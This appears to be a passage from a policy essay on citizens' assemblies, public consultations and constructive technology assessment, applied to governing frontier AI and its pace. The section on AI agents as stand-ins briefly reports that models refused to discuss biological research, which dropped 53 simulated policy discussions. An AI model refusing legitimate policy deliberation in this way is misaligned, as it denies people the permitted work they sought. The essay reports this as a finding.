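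After selection, members enter the learning phase, in which the choice of experts matters most. In Britain four academics advised on the evidence, and the experts had written most of the options before the members arrived. French members could ask for particular speakers and topics, and some of them got a planned discussion of the carbon tax removed from the programme, but the organisers decided how long each speaker had. Courant (2021), who observed the sessions, reports in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* that a representative of the environment ministry had 50 minutes in front of the whole convention, while a think tank that wanted the economy to shrink had five. Many speakers also avoided open disagreement, which made political choices look like technical ones. Demski and colleagues cite research on an Irish assembly in which proposals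 did better when speakers explained them well and mentioned them often. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an AI assembly would have to divide speaking time with particular care.

Next, members discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with a facilitator to keep a few people from doing all the talking. The French convention paid professional facilitators, but Courant saw none at the individual tables. In some discussions, the most vocal members talked to each other while other members looked at their phones. He also objects that the organisers divided the convention into five topic groups of about 30. Tables of around five people wrote the measures and presented them quickly to the rest of their group, so in the final session most members voted on measures they had never examined. Courant thinks British members avoided this,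 but according to Demski and colleagues they also split into groups of 36 for four of their six themes. Any assembly with a broad subject has to split up or stay shallow. An assembly with one question to settle, such as how sure evaluators must be before a company holds a model back, can stay together.

The form of the vote shapes the recommendations too. On travel, British members ranked three packages that experts had put together, and their votes divided evenly between two. The final report merged those two, recommending a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a cut in car use of 2% to 5% per decade. It left out only the third package's deeper cut of 10% per decade. Because members voted on whole packages, nobody can tell which parts they liked. The French voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each and approved all but one, most with over 85% of the vote. The Dutch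 climate assembly that reported in December 2025 published clearer results. IO+ (2025) reports that its 175 members made 23 proposals, 13 of which won more than 75% support. For a risk threshold, the options on the ballot would matter even more, because members offered only 10%, 20% and 33% could not vote for 1%.

The last step is the official reply. The British committees endorsed their assembly's report and opened further inquiries, but neither they nor the government gave a formal response. The French prime minister recommended in his letter to the convention that members meet again to judge what the government had done, and they did so in February 2021.

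### Denmark: a small panel and an open decision

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed a much smaller procedure called the consensus conference. About fifteen citizens spend two weekends learning about a technology, then write questions and choose the experts who will answer them. On a third weekend they question the experts in public and write a report. The board chose the subject, but writing the questions gave the citizens more control than members of either climate assembly had. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, the board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011.

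The 1987 conference dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture, while parliament was still deciding on a biotechnology research programme. Parliament then decided not to fund work on animal genes. According to the Context Institute, a 1992 panel on the genetic manipulation of animals thought it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. The panel members based this distinction on the technology's purpose, which they could judge without training in genetics.

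The institute adds that the panel's conclusions influenced later legislation, but this is hard to verify because politicians may already have been moving in that direction. *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) provides the most direct evidence, drawing on a survey of and interviews with members of the Danish parliament and a commissioned poll on public awareness of the conferences. Joss concluded that participation works as a "facilitating mechanism" and that it is a mistake to treat it as a substitute. His view fits what happened in 1987, when the panel reported to a parliament that faced a decision and was still undecided.

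In 2011 the Danish government dissolved the Danish Board of Technology. A private foundation carries on its work and still organises consensus conferences, but a government can abolish an advisory body that depends on it, even after 24 years.

### GM Nation?: many voices, late evidence

Britain's public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops was much larger. In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which advised the government, asked for an open process to decide whether farmers could commercially grow the crops that the government was testing in field trials. In July 2002 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed to a public debate, a review of the science and a study of the economics.

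*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) is an account of the GM crops debate by its official evaluators. The debate began well, and the public had a real part in framing the questions. In November 2002, before anyone wrote the debate materials, the organisers held nine workshops to learn how ordinary people thought about GM crops. Eight of these were with members of the public who were not already active on the issue. An independent board that included people from both sides of the argument oversaw the process.

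The main debate, called GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Anybody could come to the meetings. There were six national events, about 40 hosted mostly by local councils, and more than 600 organised by local groups. The organisers estimated that 20,000 people attended, and they received 36,553 completed questionnaires. According to GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, 54% of respondents never wanted the crops grown in Britain, and only 2% accepted them in all circumstances.

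But people had chosen whether to take part in the debate. The evaluators commissioned a survey of a representative sample, which found 36% opposed to GM, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to figures that GMWatch reprinted. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, said the survey confirmed widespread worry about the risks but that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. The people missing from the debate were mostly undecided, and they would have gained the most from hearing both sides.

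The organisers had expected some skew, so they set up a control. They recruited 77 people, balanced by background, into ten groups. According to the Open University, the groups excluded anyone with much knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings the members read about GM crops and kept diaries. They completed the same questionnaire at both meetings, which let the organisers compare them with the crowds at the open events and see whether their views changed as they learned. The sample was too small for precise percentages, but the method was sound, and organisers of open consultations on AI could copy it cheaply.

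The timing did more damage, because the debate began before the results of the field trials were out. The government had commissioned the trials to find out how growing GM crops would affect farmland wildlife. In June, with the debate under way, the New Statesman (2003) reported that the Royal Society would publish the results in the autumn. MPs on the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called the exercise innovative in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), but found that it had failed to inform the wider public. One reason, in the passages that GMWatch reprinted, was that the science review, the economic study and the trial results all came out "late in the process or afterwards". The MPs mainly blamed the government, for giving the debate too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline".

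Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) record in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the government had pledged to take into account the public's views as well as those of its expert advisers. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only minor influence, and found that later policy followed other concerns with no clear input from it. In March 2004 ministers approved one GM maize in principle and refused the beet and oilseed rape, largely because of the field trials. Weeks later the maize's maker gave up on growing it in Britain. Opponents therefore got most of what they wanted, but their contributions at the 600 meetings had little to do with it.

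### France: a promise and three ways to count it

Macron set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 over a planned rise in the carbon tax. In April 2019 he promised to send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. In return the members had to produce measures ready to become law, and six legal experts helped draft them. The promise was beyond his power, because a French president can't tell parliament what to pass. The prime minister had to explain this at his first meeting with the members in October.

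In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals, having rejected only one block of proposals, which would have cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours. A week later Macron accepted 146 and refused three: a 4% tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. His promise had grown by then, and the government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he had committed himself to carrying out the other 146.

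How far he kept this promise depends on who is counting.

| Who counted, and when | Carried out as proposed | Changed, partial or under way | Rejected or not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, February 2021 | 75 measures | 71 measures | 3 measures |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 22% |

The government's figures come from Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site. They count measures as under way even if they were only in a bill that parliament had not yet debated. Courant counted the bill and the government's direct orders, also before parliament had finished with the bill. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, had four more years of evidence. Their count is the best available, although a network that promotes climate assemblies published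 it. (Demski and colleagues give the 22%, and the shares add up to 93%.)

On that count, about 30 of the 149 proposals survived intact and about 76 survived in changed form. A changed proposal could be much weaker than the original. For example, the members wanted to make ecocide a crime, but the government created a lesser offence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred proposals that offered incentives over those that imposed rules, and that more detailed proposals did better. They also found that some proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention, so its influence was larger than its critics thought.

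When the members met in February 2021, they gave the government's follow-up an average score of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 who scored it gave a zero. Giraudet and colleagues suspect that some of these were protest votes, because the same number gave zeros to measure after measure, whatever the government had done. Leaving out all 20 raises the average only to about 4.2. The same members gave 7.6 to the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life.

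Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention's members and the public were sceptical of each other, and that the convention did not generate much support for its work. But Courant cites studies in which the French would have approved nearly all the proposals. Both may be right, since people can like a measure without caring who proposed it. A referendum would have tested this, but the members voted against putting most of their measures to one, and some later regretted it. The one referendum Macron had agreed to hold, on adding the environment to Article 1 of the constitution, never took place because he couldn't get enough support in parliament.

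### Ireland: a committee, then a vote

Giraudet and colleagues single out Ireland as an important exception. Three referendums followed its early assemblies, and in two the voters agreed with the assembly. The best-known case is abortion, which the Irish constitution had effectively banned since 1983. In 2016 parliament passed a resolution setting up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, with abortion first on its agenda. Under the resolution, a committee of both houses would examine the assembly's recommendations, and the government would respond to each one and say when it meant to hold any referendum.

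In April 2017, after five weekends of hearings, 87% of the members who voted said the constitution's article on abortion should not stay as it was. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the assembly's advice in public, taking its own evidence through the autumn. It agreed that the article should go, but preferred simple repeal to the assembly's idea of replacing it with a clause that let parliament legislate on abortion. The government chose the replacement, and 66% of voters approved it in a referendum in May 2018.

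The other two votes came from an earlier convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved its proposal for same-sex marriage, and on the same day 73% rejected its proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. An assembly can misjudge public opinion, and a referendum shows when it has. In March 2024, voters also heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of an assembly on gender equality, after the government had softened the wording on care.

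Ireland's success depended partly on conditions that other countries lack. Its constitution can only be changed by referendum, so on abortion the government could not quietly adopt part of the assembly's advice and drop the rest. The question was also narrow enough to put on a ballot. No law requires a vote on how much risk from AI is acceptable, so a designer who wants the Irish result would have to create that requirement.

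### Seeing trouble before the first meeting

Most of these failures were visible in advance to anyone who compared the plan with the calendar and the powers of the people involved.

| Failure | What it looks like beforehand | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is already taken, or will rest on other grounds | The question asks "how" when "whether" is in dispute; nobody can say which result would change the outcome | The name of the decision-maker, the date of the decision, and an example of advice that would alter it |
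| Evidence arrives late | A study the government has commissioned is due after the last meeting | A calendar with both sets of dates, and a delay if they clash |
| Someone breaks a promise of influence | The person promising lacks the power to deliver | A commitment from each body that would have to act |
| Recruitment is skewed | The doors are open to all, or there are quotas for age and region but none for opinion | A survey of the public before the start, with the same questions the members answer |

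Late or vague objectives are another warning sign, because organisers who can't say what success would look like will have trouble showing later that anyone listened. Rowe and colleagues report that the board running GM Nation? had not settled its written objectives by the first workshop and had no money for an evaluation. The evaluators worked unpaid, and they found most of the objectives they eventually received, such as being "innovative", too vague to measure.

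With frontier AI, the most likely of these failures is that the decision has already been made. The GM programme took a year from the minister's letter to the last meeting, and the French convention lasted nearly nine months. A company decides within weeks whether to release a model. An assembly convened to consider one model would probably report after the company had released the next one, which is a good reason to ask it about limits that apply to many models.

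Late evidence is harder to avoid with AI, because some of it can't be published. The GM debate suffered because the trial results came out after it, and an AI assembly might never see the equivalent results. The assembly can still be useful if the organisers tell members at the start what kind of evidence is missing and ask what they would want done if that evidence turned out to be unfavourable.

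### Should the advice bind anyone?

Defenders of assemblies answer much of this criticism by saying that assemblies are meant only to advise. The organisers of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate wrote in their English summary that the idea was "not to replace representative democracy, but to pave the way for it". Joss drew a similar conclusion from his interviews with Danish politicians. On this view, a government that adopts a fifth of the proposals intact and half of them in another form has listened, and parliament is entitled to rewrite the rest.

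The 150 members of France's climate assembly were unelected, and they were more pro-environment than the population they represented. Giraudet and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that assemblies become shortcuts that bypass the rest of the public if governments rely on them too much. Making an assembly's decisions binding would also give companies and campaigners a much stronger motive to influence its members.

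The defence can excuse any outcome. The British government could say that GM Nation? had informed its decision, and no evidence would prove otherwise. Courant would solve this by committing beforehand to a referendum on an assembly's entire report. Terra Nova, whose director co-chaired the convention's governance committee, proposes in *Citizen's Climate Convention* general legal rules that people could enforce in court against organisers and governments. Giraudet and colleagues want a clear commitment at the start about what will happen to the proposals.

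The last two ideas leave elected politicians free to say no, and seem better for decisions about dangerous capabilities. A government or regulator can commit to replying by a fixed date and giving a reason for each recommendation it rejects or changes, without committing to accept any of them. If an assembly sets a 10% line and the regulator prefers 33%, the regulator should have to say so publicly before evaluators test the next model. Otherwise it could wait for the test result and then choose the line that gives the answer it wants.

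## Asking the public about frontier AI

Since 2023, governments, campaigners and AI companies have consulted the public about AI in assemblies, online forums and written submissions. Most of the better-known exercises asked how a chatbot should treat its users, or what a country should want from AI in general. None asked how sure evaluators must be that a model is dangerous before a company holds it back.

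Pollsters have asked more directly about the pace of development. Austin cites one survey in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge a particular proposal. Respondents answered the question about pace without hearing evidence first, and the people who did hear evidence were mostly asked about something else.

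### Public panels and consultations

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty people, chosen by lot, met over three weekends and set out what they expected from European AI policy. The panel discussed AI as a whole, which is too broad a topic to produce a rule for any one kind of model.

In November 2023, Connected by Data, a British group that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, had taken a smaller panel of eleven members of the public to the talks and debates around the British government's AI Safety Summit. Because the summit was about frontier AI, this panel came closer to dangerous capabilities than the Belgian one did, but its members attended the fringe events and not the negotiations. They made seven recommendations, including a global governing body with citizens among its members. The panel was too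 small to represent the country, and no government was required to respond to its recommendations.

Taiwan reports the clearest effect. In 2024 its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about scam advertisements that used deepfakes (convincing AI-made imitations of real people). It then chose 447 people who matched the population and seated them at tables of ten, with AI as the facilitator. According to Tang, members had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance. Over 85% of members were happy with the final bundle of policies, and the rest could live with it. Tang says that a law followed within two months and that, according to official sources, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025.

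This is the account of the minister who ran the process, and scammers may have changed their methods for other reasons. Still, two months from assembly to law is far quicker than anything in Britain or France. Conditions were unusually good, because people had seen the scams themselves, nobody needed secret evidence to understand them, and the government that asked the question could act on the answer. Tang says the ministry also held an assembly on the public sector's use of AI and now holds one for every category of AI risk, inviting the people each one has harmed. This would be hard to copy for biological weapons, because as far as anybody knows, no one has yet been harmed by one that a model helped make, so there is no obvious group to invite.

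Public deliberation on AI in the United States has mostly been local. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, and panels in Utah. Such bodies can advise on how local agencies use AI, but they have little power over a training run in another state.

The official exercise that came closest to addressing dangerous capabilities was a written consultation. In February 2024 the US government asked for comments on whether developers of "dual-use" models, powerful ones that could also do serious harm, should publish the weights. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 326 replies, about three quarters of them from individuals. A third of those individuals were anonymous, and this group strongly favoured open models. The replies don't show what Americans think, since anyone could write in and enthusiasts for open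 software had the most reason to.

Aaronson and Moreno found a similar weakness in two broader consultations. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on its plans for ethical AI, more than half of them from academics. None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and officials gave little sign of having used the submissions.

### What the companies asked

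Companies have reached many more people. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group could settle questions of AI policy, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Most of the figures below come from Hélène Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, advised OpenAI on its programme and wrote the essay to press the companies to do more.

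| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Dangerous capabilities or pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta with Stanford University, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | No |
| Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Only as rules for what the chatbot should do |
| OpenAI with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | A survey of 1,000 Americans, then a roundtable | Which risks from AI matter most | Partly; people ranked risks but set no limits |
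| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public views | No |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Openness with users, cultural sensitivity, storing data | No |
| Stanford with Meta and other companies, 2025 | People in the United States and India | What AI agents should do for their users | No |
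| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for | No |

Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, went furthest in using the public's answers. Participants proposed principles for an AI model and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model on it. In some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own list, so public input can improve a product as well as make it more legitimate.

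But Anthropic didn't consult the public regularly. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, and Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore is just as critical of OpenAI, whose programme "never amounted to anything close" to what its reach allowed.

OpenAI's ranking of risks is the closest to what a closed group would need, because someone has to decide which dangers evaluators should test for. According to another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang thought the main message was that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust a single set of values for everyone behind closed doors. This was an early impression, given before the organisers had finished their report.

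In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, names three limits of such exercises. The companies set the agenda, so key questions are often left out. The public's input is only advisory. The process also has weaknesses, such as online-only formats, narrow samples, screening out people who know nothing about AI, and unclear results. Chwalisz asks whether a process commissioned by the organisations it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight, or only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

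DemocracyNext promotes the alternative, so it has an interest in the answer, but the table supports the complaint about the agenda. None of the seven exercises asked whether a company should build or release something. That limit does the most harm because better methods can't fix it. Even a perfectly drawn sample of people gives no guidance on thresholds if they discuss only cultural sensitivity.

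The process gaps are easier to fix. A company could offer in-person meetings and drop the screening questions. It could also promise beforehand to answer each recommendation about its thresholds, as the Irish government had to do for recommendations on abortion. This promise would be a small burden unless the company meant to ignore the advice.

### AI agents as stand-ins

Google DeepMind has tested a way around both the shortage of time and the problem of secrecy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI agent that interviews them and then argues for them in a discussion with other agents. They suggest that such agents could take part in decisions that rely on private information companies and governments can't readily share, such as attack code, even if the people they represent never see it.

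The main experiment had 746 participants, who each helped divide an AI safety budget using three methods. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four agents playing other people. In another, an agent spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy on its own. Participants liked taking part themselves most, having an agent second, and the single model least. On a scale where the single model scores 0 and taking part in person scores 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. People also changed their views more when they took part directly.

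The comparison leaves out discussion with other people, which is what an assembly offers. Even in the direct version, each participant talked only with machines. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using the agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

Their other results are a stronger warning. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing invented people, they compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 among four priorities and the group chose 25 each, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the two budgets are 80% alike. This score was higher when the person had told the agent to write at greater length, cooperate less, or state its preferences in numbers. It was also higher for agents that spoke later. Agents running on Claude did better too, and those running on a Mistral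 model did worst. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or who got a better model, would therefore have more say.

Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 discussions and dropped 53 because the models refused to discuss biological research. A process that depends on commercial models could lose conversations about dangerous capabilities in the same way, unless a company switched the refusals off. There is also no evidence yet on how people would feel about a result that rests on secrets. An agent that had seen a confidential test could tell its owner how it voted but not why. The owner couldn't check whether it had weighed the evidence as they would have, and would have to trust one more closed process. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that parts of AI-assisted deliberation work in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably elsewhere.

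### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Campaigners have also tried to bring the public into international talks. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about thirty supporting organisations, launched a white paper in Geneva in July 2026, around the time of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign wants local community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to feed into such meetings. Some of its ideas go back to the *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) by Connected by Data, which runs the campaign's secretariat for now. The discussion set out several models, including one in which partners in many countries would hold local dialogues to a common plan and combine the findings. In another, an expert group would pay existing assemblies to take up AI questions.

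The case for the track, in a summary from the Social Science Research Council, is that evidence about AI often lags behind its effects and leaves out much of the world's population. That is a good reason to start with communities, which notice harms that official statistics miss. Starting with communities works less well for dangerous capabilities, which they can't observe until someone uses them. Neither those capabilities nor the pace of development appears in the campaign's three published goals. At the end of July the campaign sent recommendations for the next Dialogue, and it spent September designing a toolkit for community assemblies, so it has a plan for consulting people but no results yet.

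### An assembly as a witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose an assembly that would deal directly with the pace of AI development. They start with recent calls from within the industry to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, and Altman agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international slowdown. The race went on anyway, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

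Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt. A group of hunters can bring down a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by racing, whatever the others do.

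Some invented numbers show why trust matters so much. Say a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each player and racing is worth 5, while a player who holds back as another races gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that all the others hold back, then holding back is the better choice when

*q* × 10 > 5,

so *q* has to be above 50%. With two governments, each only needs to think the other is more likely than not to keep its word. With six companies, all five of the others have to hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 87% reliable.

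Inspection changes the sum even if nobody becomes more trustworthy. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheat early enough for the others to restart and save a value of 3. Holding back is then better when

*q* × 10 + (1 − *q*) × 3 > 5,

which needs only a 29% chance, and each of the five other companies need only be about 78% reliable. This is the argument for verification. Landemore and Tang say it also takes a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so their word wouldn't satisfy a rival, let alone a rival government. The proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

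The argument depends on whether this is a stag hunt. If winning the race while the others hold back is worth 12, a player will race even when certain that the others will hold back, so inspection won't help. President Trump seems to see it that way. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader.

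How well that reply works depends on the odds of ruin. In Tang's *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If ruin counts as zero, a win worth 12 with a 10% chance of ruin is worth 10.8, which still beats the shared slowdown. At 20% it is worth 9.6 and doesn't. Counting extinction as zero favors racing, since most people would rate extinction far below losing a race. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still face different expected payoffs, because they disagree about how likely ruin is or how bad it would be. An assembly could at least show how bad people think ruin would be.

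### What the witness would have to see

Witnesses who have seen nothing can only repeat what the evaluators said, but showing them everything would mean they carry dangerous material home to dozens of countries. Tang leans strongly towards openness. Two days before the essay came out, Tang said in an interview for Japanese television, recorded in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, that every check on AI from now on must be "thoroughly open and transparent". In an earlier conversation, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argued for letting outsiders openly attack frontier models to find their faults, as computer security researchers do, and against relying only on the kind of secrecy that surrounds nuclear weapons.

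Publishing evidence about the pace of AI development is more workable than it sounds. An attacker would gain very little from knowing whether a training run has stopped, when it restarted or roughly how much computing power it used. Outsiders couldn't establish the dates of OpenAI's pause this autumn, but a witness with access to the logs could have published them. The evidence about pace that companies would most like to hide is mainly commercially sensitive, which is a weak reason for hiding it.

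Openness is much harder to defend when the question is whether it is safe to start again. That depends on what the model can do, and the proof may be a working attack. An assembly would then need someone it trusts to examine the evidence for it, which brings back the problem of whom the other side would believe. The members could choose the inspectors from a list that no company or government controls, much as Danish panels chose their own experts. A rival would have more reason to trust these inspectors than ones the companies picked, though perhaps not enough.

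### The case against

The usual complaint about assemblies is that their members lack expertise, and research partly answers it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that studies have found mini-publics deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are not easily swayed by how elites frame an issue. The unequal speaking times at the French convention are a reason to be cautious about the last finding.

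Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* instead proposes a representative council of 100 people. After three months of training, members would serve for two years and choose three AI constitutions from those the companies and others had submitted. The training would help, but experts from government and industry would prepare the material, and after two years with that material the members might think more like insiders than like the public they came from.

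The complaint applies more strongly to a witness than to an assembly that sets limits, because a witness may have to judge whether a company is hiding a second training run. This judgment is closer to the technical diagnosis that Xiyue would not leave to assemblies.

Authority is a harder problem, because no government has to obey an assembly that is independent of governments. Landemore, who proposed a global constitution for AI in an August essay, compared its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained weight over decades. She admitted that many signatories violate the Declaration daily. States that refused to take part would risk exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips. But other governments would have to impose those penalties, and the United States, which has most of the leverage over chips,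 is one of the two governments the scheme needs to restrain. Tang's favourite precedent, the Montreal Protocol, was a treaty between states that set a fixed date for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

It is also unclear whether drawing members by lot would make them credible. American officials might suspect that Beijing had coached the Chinese members, and Chinese officials might have similar suspicions about an assembly that met in New York and was funded by American foundations. People trust an assembly in their own country partly because they see its members as like themselves, and that works less well between rival countries.

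In a 2024 piece for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalled arguing with the philosopher John Tasioulas that a citizens' assembly, with members from all over the world, should join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. This proposal has been less discussed than the global version, but it would give the assembly legal powers and access to confidential documents, which directors already have. It would do nothing about rival companies or China.

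Speed is a weaker objection to an assembly on pace than to one that has to rule on a single model. Landemore's answer in August was to work in three stages. AI models would first consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. Online discussions between people would then test it, and national assemblies and a final global one could amend or replace it. Landemore is frank about the first stage. It would run on the companies' own platforms, and an investigation by *The Economist* found that 25 frontier models often held more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. A draft produced like this could fix the terms of debate before the slower stages began. *A slow process that starts from a company's summary of what people want has already lost some of its independence.*

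Some critics think assemblies are the wrong model of a democratic public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that prominent research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, and that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund work on democracy in the same terms. An assembly can appeal to a company because it is polite, meets when someone pays for it, and disbands afterwards. Publics in the ordinary sense form around a grievance, and they recruit, protest, strike and vote people out of office. On 29 September, while the companies' leaders were signing the accord in Washington, self-selected protesters stood outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco.

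Relying on protest movements alone is a problem because people who protest against AI are probably no more typical of the public than the crowds at GM Nation? were. An assembly can show whether other people share a movement's views. But if a government ignores an assembly's report, only organised people can make it face political consequences. An assembly's designer therefore has a better chance of getting an answer from the government by inviting campaigners to give evidence and letting them follow what happens to the recommendations.

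## Bringing developers and critics together early: constructive technology assessment

Constructive technology assessment brings developers together with people who may have to buy, insure or regulate a technology, while its design is still open. In a citizens' assembly, developers speak and then leave the members to write their advice, but here they stay in the discussion. The organisers want developers to go back to work with a better idea of how others will react, and they don't ask the group for a verdict.

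### Collingridge's dilemma

The method responds to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then, firms have built factories and customers rely on the product. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that even with good evidence, somebody needs the legal authority and political support to act.

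Collingridge's own remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. Constructive technology assessment aims to identify some of a technology's consequences earlier. Many of them depend on how other people respond to the technology, such as whether insurers will cover it or shops will stock it, and an organiser can ask those people in advance.

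### How the method began

In 1984 the Dutch government published a policy on integrating science and technology into society. According to van Est's *Technology Assessment for sustainable development*, the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, now the Rathenau Institute, followed in 1986, and its main audience is the Dutch parliament. One of the organisation's early projects, published in 1987, set out the new method of constructive technology assessment. Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, worked on that project and later developed the method with the historian Johan Schot.

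Earlier technology assessment studied a technology's likely effects. These studies mostly helped the officials who control technology, while other ministries and firms went on promoting it. Some developers called the studies "technology harassment". In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip moved the focus from assessing impacts to broadening the design. In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) wanted all interested parties to meet early and keep meeting as the design progressed.

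The theory behind the workshops distinguishes insiders, who are committed to making a technology succeed, from outsiders, who can choose something else. For example, a hospital that wants faster blood tests doesn't care whether they come from a new chip or a better courier. Insiders tend to treat outsiders' questions as obstacles and answer them by repeating the technology's promise. They also tend to deal with business partners first, regulators next and the wider public last, so they learn of public objections when the technology is hardest to change.

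### One exercise from start to finish

In the 2000s NanoNed, the Dutch national programme for nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), paid researchers to try the method. One of them, van Merkerk (2007), describes his exercise in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*. It ran from May 2005 to February 2006 and dealt with the lab-on-a-chip, a device that moves tiny amounts of fluid through channels for uses such as medical tests.

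He first studied the field, drawing on about 20 interviews, and wrote two three-page briefings, one on its history and one on the science. He invited scientists, companies, health professionals, policymakers, investors and health insurers, and added people his interviewees suggested. He then visited each participant for an hour or two to help them build a scenario, an account of how the technology, its market, and the politics and culture around it might develop. This produced 54 scenarios. He put anonymous versions on a private website so that, for example, a chip designer could read what an insurer expected.

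Each participant then attended one of four afternoon workshops, and 90% of those invited came. Van Merkerk varied the workshops to see what mattered. Two began with participants presenting their scenarios, and two with a list of the issues on which the scenarios differed most. He also compared insider-only groups with mixed groups.

Thirteen people came to the mixed workshop on 1 February 2006 and voted on which of ten issues to discuss. The real market for the chips in 2010 got the most votes, with eight, and the privacy of genetic information got none. The group spent half an hour on the market and the next half hour on their concern that nobody was developing some useful devices. One person suggested small coalitions to build, use and pay for trials. A ten-minute brainstorm produced more than fifty possible applications, and the group scored its favourites for feasibility and desirability.

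The vote on privacy shows a weakness in the choice of participants. Van Merkerk invited people for their professional roles, and apparently none of them had a professional reason to put privacy first, whereas a patient might have done so.

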